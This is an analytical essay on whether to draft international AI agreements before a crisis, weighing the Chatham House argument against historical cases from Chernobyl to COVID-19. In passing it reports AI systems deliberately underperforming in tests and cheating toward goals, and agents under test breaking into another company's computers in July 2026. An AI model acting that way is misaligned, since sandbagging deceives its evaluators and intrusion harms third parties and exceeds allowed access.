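# Preparing international AI agreements before a crisis makes them possible

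## The argument for preparing now, and the terms it needs

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments between governments about how states and companies may build, test and use AI systems. Governments have already signed many, including declarations at summits, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Most agreements so far call for transparency, sort uses of AI by risk or rely on voluntary restraint. Few are meant to limit how capable the most advanced systems become.

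People disagree about whether anything stronger is achievable. Sceptics argue that binding international coordination on advanced AI is too intractable to pursue first. Advocates of preparing now accept most of that argument, but reply that even if agreement is impossible today, a shock could make it possible for a short time, and the work people do beforehand will determine the result.

### The sceptics' case

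*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out the sceptics' case in full before replying to it. The first obstacle is rivalry. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Smaller states mostly want access to the technology, which makes them less interested in strict rules. International institutions can enforce little against a great power, and the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to reduce texts to what every member will accept. Private companies, meanwhile, control the technology and outspend the regulators. The paper cites a December 2025 estimate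 that the largest cloud companies would put $527 billion into capital spending in 2026, compared with the €1 billion that the EU allotted to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. The parties also disagree about facts. Companies run most of the tests on their own models, public trust in scientific and government bodies has fallen, and nobody can enforce a treaty whose members dispute whether a breach has happened.

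This describes conditions in March 2026, which could change. Wilkinson and colleagues call binding, enforceable coordination close to impossible, though they allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains. They conclude that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and that an AI crisis could bring them to that point. The quality of any rules that follow would depend heavily on technical and institutional preparation, so they favour preparing now, whereas a sceptic would put effort elsewhere first. They say a crisis is not desirable, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best" to states reaching a common solution ahead of time.

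### Five premises

Taken apart, the preparation argument has five premises.

1. A suitable shock is likely enough to come, and to come in time.
2. The shock would make agreement politically possible where it was not possible before.
3. What governments then agree depends on what someone had prepared.
4. Work done now will still be usable when the shock comes.
5. The work costs little and does not displace better work.

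The words "suitable" and "in time" are important in the first premise. A minor incident would not prompt an agreement, and one that did irreversible damage would come too late for an agreement to prevent it. Wilkinson and colleagues use a classification from the 2025 International AI Safety Report to describe crises caused by malicious use (a small group engineers a pathogen with AI help), malfunction (an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target) and society's dependence on AI (several major providers fail at once). They do not estimate how likely any of these crises is.

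People often combine the second and third premises, but one can be true without the other. Leaders might be willing to sign an agreement after a shock but have no text to sign, or a good draft might be ready but leaders unwilling to sign it. Preparing a draft in advance solves only the first problem, and even then it adds little if diplomats could write an adequate text in a few weeks. Some would say they did so after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the standard example in this debate.

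The fourth premise is harder to defend because AI changes so fast. A rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations (a compute threshold) may cover the wrong systems a few years later. Wilkinson and colleagues would settle a draft's scope and function early and leave the rest adjustable.

They support the fifth premise, that preparation costs little, by arguing that in calm times states can draft agreements without immediately committing resources or settling the most contentious questions. That seems right for documents. But they also want governments to fund AI institutes with formal crisis mandates and to invest more in hardware and monitoring tools that would make rules enforceable, which would cost much more. The premise therefore needs to be assessed separately for each kind of preparation.

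The probabilities of the first four also multiply. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a 24 per cent chance. Preparing could still be worthwhile if the agreement matters enough and the preparation takes few resources, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth.

### How a policy window opens

The theory behind the second and third premises comes from the study of domestic politics. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed it by studying US federal policy on health care and transport in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. His 1984 book describes three largely independent streams of activity. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention, which officials learn about through statistics,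 feedback on existing programmes or a disaster. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts, civil servants and advocates have developed. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood.

Most of the time the streams do not meet. When they do, a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Somebody has to use it, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and money into showing that their favoured solution answers the current problem.

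Kingdon was explaining how an issue gets onto a government's agenda. The preparation argument uses his term more ambitiously, for a short period in which governments can *adopt* a policy that was politically out of reach. Scholars have since extended his framework in that direction, to decisions, implementation and international bodies, above all the EU. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, critics still complain that its users define the central concepts inconsistently. The framework helps identify the conditions that have to coincide, but it is weak evidence that rivals will agree to a treaty once those conditions are met.

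The months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 show both the use and the limits of the map. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, treats them as a policy window. The chatbot had 100 million users within two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, EU legislators amended their AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. No binding international agreement came of this, and the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 ended in a non-binding declaration. We cannot tell from this episode whether a finished treaty text would have helped, because the governments that mattered had shown no wish for a treaty.

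Kingdon also coined the phrase "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem into view. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the concept precise enough to measure. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is concentrated on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time (definition reproduced in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). He wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

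AI harms may not be sudden enough to count as focusing events. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months. AI harms that arrive in small steps would not fit it either. People might instead get used to each step (habituation), so that no single event alarms them.

Research on focusing events is less encouraging than popular uses of the idea suggest. Many disasters never prompt the mobilisation that changes an agenda, and the work reviewed by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues suggests that windows for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. School shootings in the United States draw attention but seldom change policy, and some laws passed after disasters do little more than fund existing programmes. But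 the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so a crisis can open the kind of window the argument needs. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that after such an event some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. People who bring a draft agreement are therefore likely to face opponents who have also prepared.

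### The ideas "lying around"

To support the third premise, advocates like to quote the economist Milton Friedman. He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic task of people like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until then. People often date the remark to 1962, as does a page from the UNDP, the UN's development agency, but it comes from the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, which was first published in 1962.

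Friedman stated this as a conviction and offered no cases to support it. The same preface shows that ideas can go unused for a very long time, which fits poorly with his claim. His book had listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, and by his own count only one of them, military conscription, had ended by the time he wrote the new preface. He also credited the change in the climate of opinion to experience rather than books.

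American legislation offers somewhat better support. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm points to the 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The law followed the SolarWinds hack and drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public in 2020. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support formed the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. This second case shows that the third premise holds for bad proposals as well as good ones, because a crisis can help pass whatever is ready, including measures that many people regret. In both cases, gabsherm notes, the successful proposals came through relationships inside government. Both are also laws that one legislature could pass without a rival power's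 consent.

### Warning shots

Writers on AI governance usually speak of warning shots, which are events short of irreversible catastrophe that make an extreme AI risk vivid to governments and the public. The term overlaps with Birkland's focusing event, but a warning shot must also alert people to a danger larger than the event itself. If a bank's AI system fails and customers lose their savings, the event may focus attention on banking software without anyone learning about extreme risk. A laboratory demonstration that hurts no one could, in principle, be a warning shot.

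The argument depends on how widely "warning shot" is defined. The Option Space defines it very widely, to include actual harm, news of potential harm (as when scientists found the ozone hole) and displays of capability, with ChatGPT as an arguable case. Warning shots in this sense are common, so the first premise is easy to accept, but the second is hard to accept because most of them have changed little. The same newsletter notes that evidence of AI systems deliberately underperforming when researchers test them, or cheating to reach their goals, has led to no international action. If the term covers only large-scale harm across several borders, a warning shot would plausibly move governments, but it may not come, or may not come in time. An advocate who uses the wide definition for the first premise and the narrow one for the second has assumed the conclusion.

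### What there is to prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. Their argument implies five kinds of things to have ready before a crisis.

The first thing to prepare is the text of an agreement, written before there is the political will to sign it. Wilkinson and colleagues call such drafts "off-the-shelf" and want them made of modules that states can adopt separately, such as a duty to notify others of serious incidents. Governments also need ways to verify that others are keeping an agreement. Some of these may depend on technology that does not yet exist at scale, such as chips that report how their owners use them, and governments could not produce it within a month of a shock, however willing they were. They need channels to one another, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and their experts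 need contacts of their own. They need standing institutions that already have some authority, such as the AI safety institutes or the UN's Scientific Panel. Finally, they need a response plan that sets out who may decide what, which conditions trigger those powers, and who explains to the public what has happened.

In Kingdon's terms, texts and verification methods contribute to the policy stream. Channels and institutions may help slightly in the politics stream, by giving rivals a way to talk and a source of facts they might both accept, but nothing on the list can make a government want an agreement.

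Wilkinson and colleagues say that states must align on key obligations at the earliest draft stage, but they only partly explain why states would do so if the deadlock is as deep as they claim. They propose separating drafting from consent, so that governments can work on a text while putting off decisions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty. This makes drafting feasible but leaves the hardest questions for the crisis, when there is least time to settle them. Outside experts can draft without any government's agreement, but then nobody has tested whether states would accept the result.

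### Pressing, preparing and waiting

People in this debate confuse three positions. Some press for agreement now, as more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts did at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 when they called for global "red lines", limits on AI that no one may cross. Others accept that governments will not sign yet, and work on what governments will need when they might sign. Still others merely wait for a shock to change the politics.

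Preparing and waiting rest on the same forecast but differ in what people do about it. Preparing often involves the same work as pressing, despite their different forecasts, since both need draft texts and conversations with experts on the other side. The sceptics' objection to pressing, that governments will not sign, therefore does not apply to preparing. The strongest objection to preparing is that in practice it becomes waiting. The Option Space argues against waiting for one dramatic event and recommends that governments use each smaller incident to build capacity and test how they coordinate.

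The argument for preparing now does not require hoping for a shock. Its first premise is a forecast of one, and a person can accept that forecast while working to prevent the shock. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a shock, but The Option Space quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as saying that he hoped for a warning shot that year.

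## What past crises produced, and what had been prepared before them

The third premise of the preparation argument is that what governments agree to after a shock depends on what someone had already prepared. Writers in this debate usually test it on a handful of crises in nuclear power, arms control, the environment, finance, cybersecurity and public health. In the four crises that led to agreements most people count as successes, much of the groundwork predated the shock, and the agreement rarely went further than the groundwork had. But governments also had a full text in one of the failures, so a text alone does not produce an agreement.

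### Three nuclear accidents

Advocates usually cite Chernobyl for how quickly agreements followed it. After a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that oversees civil nuclear power, adopted two binding conventions. One requires states to warn others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could cross a border, and the other sets out how states request and provide emergency help.

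The idea was much older. The agency had kept a plan for sending help to its members since 1959. In the mid-1960s it worked on a draft multilateral agreement on emergency assistance but came to regard it as unattainable, according to Tonhauser and Wetherall (2019), two of the agency's lawyers. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967 for governments to adapt, and several European countries signed bilateral agreements from 1977, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 overview for the agency's bulletin.

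In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and none harmed another country. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States still asked the agency to convene governments to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. Members saw the benefits of a binding treaty but expected the negotiation to take a long time, so they first wrote advisory guidelines that negotiators might use later. The agency published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notification in January 1985.

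Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty, but it produced most of the material for the next treaty. It also led the International Atomic Energy Agency to start sending teams to review plant safety at the host's request, and to set up a system for reporting incidents. American plant operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators worldwide copied its methods after Chernobyl.

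Judging by a comparison of the texts, the negotiators of 1986 took a good deal from the guidelines. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), a state should report an event if radioactive material has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The same six words appear in the opening article of the draft convention in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The lists of what a state must tell its neighbours also match almost item by item: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, its likely course, the character of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures. Both texts call for contact points available at any hour. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States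 and the Soviet Union, had taken part in the meetings on the notification guidelines. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Cold War tensions had blocked binding conventions before 1986, but the two blocs had already been working together on this subject for years.

The Chernobyl negotiators worked fast, but they had existing guidelines to build on. The IAEA's board called for the two agreements on 21 May 1986, and experts from 62 states met on 21 July and agreed both texts by consensus on 15 August, less than four weeks later. The volume of documents on the conventions that the IAEA later published contains both sets of guidelines as well as working drafts of both agreements. The experts mainly added legal force, a reach beyond immediate neighbours, and a role for the agency in passing on warnings. Without the guidelines, they might have needed some weeks or months more. It would be hard to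 argue that they could not have written the notification convention at all, since it has only seventeen articles and the last seven are standard closing clauses.

The guidelines probably had more influence on what the convention covers. The experts of the early 1980s had worked on warning and assistance, and governments agreed on those subjects in 1986. The duty to notify covers accidents at any reactor, including military ones, but not accidents with nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear powers declared they would report voluntarily. Some governments complained that the duty to report promptly was too weak. Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors safely. People had suggested a convention on that since the 1960s, but governments preferred recommendations, and they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after the explosion. Cameron (2009),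 in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls the 1986 conventions a considerable achievement that nevertheless shows how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters at home. The duty to notify has since spread widely, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Governments had more in place by then than in 1986, including a stronger agency, a network of experts and several treaties. Within six months they adopted a non-binding action plan. One of its twelve areas concerned international law, where the main emphasis, according to the IAEA, was on carrying out the existing treaties effectively. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter design requirements.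 A diplomatic conference in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment, and governments issued a non-binding declaration instead.

The shock may have been too weak abroad, since nearly all the harm fell on Japan. The earlier treaties may also have already covered most of what governments could agree on. Either or both may be true, but in each case good institutions and a proposed text were not enough when governments did not want new obligations.

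### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the closest match to the argument for preparing agreements before a crisis. The parties were rivals, the subject was a strategic technology, and the treaty was based on a text that one side had rejected before the crisis.

Preparation for a test ban began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a monitoring network could detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that about 180 control posts could detect most explosions down to roughly five kilotons, and that inspectors would have to visit the site when instruments could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Formal negotiations opened that October. Within a few months, new American data from underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than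 the Geneva experts had believed. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, but the Soviet Union saw inspections as a licence to spy, and the talks stalled over how many there should be.

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections on the parties' territory. The other banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It required no inspections because each side could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts, and the Cuban missile crisis began seven weeks after they were submitted.

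After it, the two leaders tried for the full ban. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans, who had started at eight to ten, came down to seven. Neither moved further. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty on 25 July, working from the Western partial draft of the year before. Ministers signed it on 5 August, nine months after the crisis. (Moscow and Washington had agreed on their hotline in June.)

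This is good evidence that a draft prepared in advance can be used, even between enemies and even after it has been refused. It also shows the limits of what the crisis made possible, since governments banned only the kinds of tests they knew how to verify. The superpowers moved their tests underground and continued them for almost three more decades. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

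Other factors besides the crisis and the draft also shaped the outcome. The public in many countries was alarmed about radioactive fallout in food and milk, which was a reason to stop atmospheric tests in particular. The Soviet Union was falling out with China in the same weeks and had its own reasons to want better relations with the West. Weapons designers on both sides wanted to continue testing, so a full ban might have failed even if seismologists had solved the detection problem. France and China had not taken part and did not sign.

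### The ozone hole

Governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments began drafting the convention in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and adopted it in Vienna in March 1985. British scientists reported the hole that May.

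The Vienna convention committed its parties to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Governments had tried to add limits but could not agree on their form, because the United States and its allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans while the European Community wanted to cap production. They agreed to keep working towards a protocol and aim for 1987. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the news of the ozone hole.

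The framework and even the deadline were in place before the shock, and how much the shock then contributed is disputed. Negotiators chose not to base the protocol on the ozone hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later insisted that the hole had not driven the talks. But it certainly raised public attention, and it is hard to believe that delegates ignored it. Industry's position had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. If the company had still opposed the treaty, the hole might have had a much smaller effect.

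The first protocol was modest. It required countries to cut CFC use by about half by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. It left out several other chemicals that destroy ozone, and the fund to help poorer countries comply came only in 1990. But the negotiators had included a procedure for tightening the limits without a new treaty, and governments used it repeatedly. They have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990, and the Kigali Amendment extended the protocol to another group of gases.

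### The financial crisis

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies whose finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, held their first summit. At their second summit, on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the collapse, they created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their rules.

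Wilkinson and colleagues use the response to the 2008 financial crisis as their model of a successful response, which they call interventionist. They attribute its success to four conditions: all major economies were losing money at once, experts understood how the losses spread, the institutions already existed, and a few officials had emergency powers to act without the usual vetoes. Two examples support their point about institutions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999, with more members and a wider mandate. The Basel III international rules on bank capital came from a committee that dated from the 1970s and had issued its first capital rules in 1988.

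The FSB has no treaty behind it, and its members' commitments are not legally binding. That is partly why governments could set it up so fast, as no parliament had to ratify anything. Poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little say in the new rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues think this entrenched inequalities that persist. They also note that people still dispute how well the response worked. Central bankers had dealt with one another for decades and shared the goal of stopping the panic. The United States and China do not have that kind of relationship over advanced AI, so the FSB is better evidence of the value of standing institutions than of whether rivals would use them.

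### The anthrax letters

The failure of a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention ought to worry advocates of preparing agreements early the most, because a finished text was ready. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives its parties no way to check on one another. In 1995 a group of states began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations of relevant facilities and visits to them. In the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a complete compromise text of some 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected the text and the whole approach. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The other states were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the negotiations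 stopped.

Eight weeks later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The mailings began a week after the attacks of September 11, in the country that had blocked the protocol, and the parties to the convention were due to hold a review conference that November. According to the argument for preparation, these were excellent conditions for an agreement, because the government was frightened, a meeting was already scheduled, and ten years of technical and diplomatic work had produced a long draft.

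At the meeting, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned in disarray for a year, and when it resumed in November 2002 the parties agreed only to hold annual meetings. The US Congress tightened controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and spent heavily on biodefence.

One explanation is that the shock made Washington more afraid of biological attack without changing its view that this protocol would not help. If anything, it strengthened the wish to keep biodefence work secret. Another is that the draft did not address this kind of attack. Investigators did not name a suspect until 2008, when they concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had acted alone. Visits between states would probably not have stopped someone who already had access to the laboratory. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the outrage was over the Soviet government's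 silence, and the negotiators' text required states to report accidents. A draft seems to need a crisis that exposes the problem it addresses, and the people who write it in advance cannot choose the crisis.

### WannaCry and COVID-19

Chatham House discusses two less successful cases alongside the financial crisis. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before, but many organisations had not installed it. A lone researcher halted the spread on the evening of the attack by registering a web domain.

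Britain reorganised its handling of cyber crises after WannaCry, but very little happened internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is only partly right, because governments did have a process at the UN, where an expert group had agreed in 2015 on voluntary norms that included sparing one another's critical infrastructure. Its successor was finishing its work when WannaCry struck in May 2017, and the next month it failed to agree on a report because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. Microsoft had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that February, but governments did not take up the idea. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with helping to clarify which targets are off limits, although they acknowledge in a footnote that the norms date from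 2015.

COVID-19 is a cautionary example. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, it was already a specialised agency with nearly every country as a member, and governments already had binding rules, the International Health Regulations. The history of those rules slightly supports preparing early. Governments asked for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow until the SARS outbreak of 2003, after which they finished it within two years.

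In 2020 governments had no draft of anything more ambitious. They decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, nearly two years into the emergency. The first full draft appeared in February 2023, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency declaration. By then the United States had left the talks, and negotiators had put off the most contentious question, which was how countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen will get a share of the resulting vaccines. They left that question to an annex, to be settled by the Assembly of May 2026. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must ratify it before it takes effect, so adoption in 2025 did not make it binding.

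An advocate of early preparation can fairly argue that the lack of a ready draft hurt the negotiations, because governments were willing to negotiate in 2021 and much of that willingness had gone by the time they had a text. A critic can reply that the delay came from a conflict of interest between rich and poor countries over vaccines, which would have affected an earlier draft too. Wilkinson and colleagues lean towards other explanations: a weakened WHO, arguments over where the virus came from, distrust of experts, and governments that bought up vaccines for their own populations first.

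### The cases together

| Shock | What existed before it | What governments agreed, and how long it took | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 1958 expert study of detection; two Western draft treaties of August 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, nine months | Underground tests; inspections |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA; model assistance agreements of 1967 | No treaty; voluntary guidelines after five to six years | Any binding duty |
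| Ozone hole, 1985 | Vienna convention; target date for a protocol | Montreal Protocol, 28 months | Full phase-out; several chemicals; a fund for poorer countries |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA; guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Two conventions, five months | Reactor safety rules; a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Complete draft protocol, which the US had rejected in July | Annual meetings only, after 14 months | All verification |
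| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Forum; G20 finance ministers; Basel committee | Financial Stability Board, under seven months, not binding | Legal force; a voice for most poorer countries |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA; several safety treaties | Action plan, six months, not binding | New binding safety duties |
| WannaCry, 2017 | UN norms of 2015; a UN expert group in session | Nothing new | Any binding rule on cyberattacks |
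| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO; International Health Regulations | Pandemic Agreement, over five years, not open for signature when adopted | Terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines; the United States |

Two writers have tried to use such cases to identify the conditions under which a crisis leads to an agreement. Ben Norman, whose essay in The Option Space covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, names five. An institution must have the expertise and standing to bring states together, the cause of the harm must be clear, the harm must cross borders, the political incentives of the main states must line up, and solutions must be ready to use. He warns that the conditions overlap and that his list is a rough map with no predictive power.

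Most of these conditions do not clearly separate the successes in the table from the failures. An institution was in place for the failures at Three Mile Island, Fukushima and COVID-19, while three governments wrote the test ban in Moscow without one. The cause was clear at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which produced no treaty, and unproven for the ozone hole, which did. Cross-border harm separates the cases better. It was missing or slight at Three Mile Island, at Fukushima and in the anthrax case, but it was present in the WannaCry and COVID-19 failures, so it may be close to necessary without being sufficient. (The Cuban crisis harmed few people anywhere, though it threatened everyone.) Governments had solutions available in most of the successes, but also in the anthrax failure. Only political alignment was present in every success and absent from every failure. It is also the easiest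 condition to see after the event, because the best evidence that governments' incentives had aligned is that they signed. Drafting a text in advance does less to bring about political alignment than any of the other conditions.

Wilkinson and colleagues give more than one version of the Chatham House conditions. They explain the success of the 2008 response by symmetric harm, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the facts, and concentrated authority. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they list four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to good governance, and then four traits of the events most likely to do so. The lists are similar, but "harms that affect all major powers equally" in one place becomes an alignment of incentives in another, which is a different condition. Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union and its European neighbours far more than it harmed the United States,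 yet the Soviet and US governments still agreed, whereas COVID-19 harmed every major power and drove them apart.

The other 2008 conditions have a mixed record too. Authority was concentrated for the test ban, which two leaders could decide, but not for the Chernobyl texts, which 62 states agreed by consensus. A shared understanding of the facts looks more important. In the test ban, the two sides prohibited the tests they trusted instruments to detect, but not those for which they disputed the readings. Existing institutions are the only element on all three Chatham House lists and on Norman's. Every binding agreement in the table except the test ban came from a body that existed before the crisis.

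None of the three Chatham House lists includes an agreement drafted in advance, although the paper's leading recommendation is to write one. Wilkinson and colleagues infer the value of "pre-negotiated frameworks" from the financial crisis, but what mattered in that crisis was a forum and its staff. Better evidence for drafting comes from cases they do not study in detail, especially the test ban. For a funder who can support only one kind of preparation, this record makes a stronger case for institutions, and for the technical work that lets rivals trust the same facts, than for treaty language.

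### Few cases, and famous ones

This evidence comes from nine cases, and the two authors offer at least nine conditions to explain them, so almost any pattern could turn up by chance. The cases are not a random sample either. Norman says that he picked well-documented ones that people already mention in discussions of AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues picked three to show different styles of response. Crises become famous partly because something came of them, while drafts written for shocks that never arrived, or that changed nothing, mostly sit in archives. Nobody has counted those drafts, so it is impossible to say how often a prepared text gets used.

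A harder problem is that preparation and political will tend to occur together. Governments spend years on a text when they already partly want the result. The states that asked for a nuclear convention after Three Mile Island did not need the guidelines to persuade them, and the European countries that signed bilateral warning agreements from 1977 had shown what they wanted long before Chernobyl. Separating the two influences would require crises in which governments were eager but had nothing ready, and others in which they had a text ready but no prior interest in it. COVID-19 comes closest to the first and the anthrax letters to the second, but the outcome of each has other explanations.

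The times to agreement are not a fair comparison either. Sharing vaccines or opening laboratories burdens a government far more than warning a neighbour about fallout, and the less burdensome agreements were naturally quicker to reach. Even if preparation had no effect, the table would still show notification duties agreed in months and a pandemic treaty in years.

Considering more crises might help, and doing so does not always weaken the advocates' argument. Only 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council required every state to stop the financing of terrorism. It took much of the language from a convention that the General Assembly had adopted in 1999 and that only four states had ratified before the attacks. The Council could do this because none of its five permanent members expected to lose anything by it, whereas limits on advanced AI would require two of them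 to give up something they value highly.

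## Judging which AI events could make agreement possible

A draft agreement on AI helps only in the right kind of crisis, so anyone preparing one needs a way to judge events, including those that have just happened. The first premise of the argument for preparation is that a suitable shock will come in time. That premise was partly tested in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

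### What an event has to do

Some researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have listed eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet to move governments toward a halt. These criteria are stricter than Birkland's for a focusing event.

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know about AI systems.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
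- Visceral: people feel it, and do not just read about it.
- Sudden: the event or its effects arrive quickly enough for people to experience a single moment.
- Unexpected: it surprises people so much that they cannot put it down to bad luck.
- Attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.
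- Response available: somebody has a worked-out policy ready, and advocates in a position to push it.

Few events could meet all eight criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. Likely events are seldom unexpected. An event terrible enough to alarm every government may come too late, and humanity could pass the point of no return without noticing. A response is available only if somebody foresaw the event, so the event has to surprise ministers but not the people who drafted the response.

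The list also suits one very ambitious goal, a halt to AI development, which governments could agree to only if they had turned against that development. A duty to notify other governments of incidents requires much less opposition. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another about accidents while many of them went on building reactors. People who draft in modules should therefore ask which criteria each module needs, since an event that isn't enough for a halt might still be enough for a notification rule.

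### Pandemics, weapons and power cuts

A pandemic that somebody started with AI help might not lead to an agreement, even though it would be terrifying and sudden, because people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 and have not settled where the 1918 influenza began. Showing that a chatbot had given advice would be harder still. The company that ran the model might have the evidence, but only if it had kept records of the conversation, was willing to cooperate and could connect the exchanges to the outbreak. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, since doctors would use it to fight the disease and governments would have a good reason to want more of it. A very severe pandemic might also occupy governments completely while AI companies carried on.

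Most military uses of AI do not provoke the kind of backlash that could make an agreement possible. The American armed forces began developing the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets in sensor data, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 people now use it. Much of this work is secret, all of it came gradually, and a government that saw a rival pull ahead would want to catch up. Armed robots produce more shocking images, but they too have been introduced gradually. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of 2026, and the press covered robot assaults as defence-industry news. The country's general staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, which is a reason to buy them. People might react differently if police robots suppressed a crowd in a rich democracy, but they might blame the police and the manufacturer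 rather than the laboratories that develop advanced AI.

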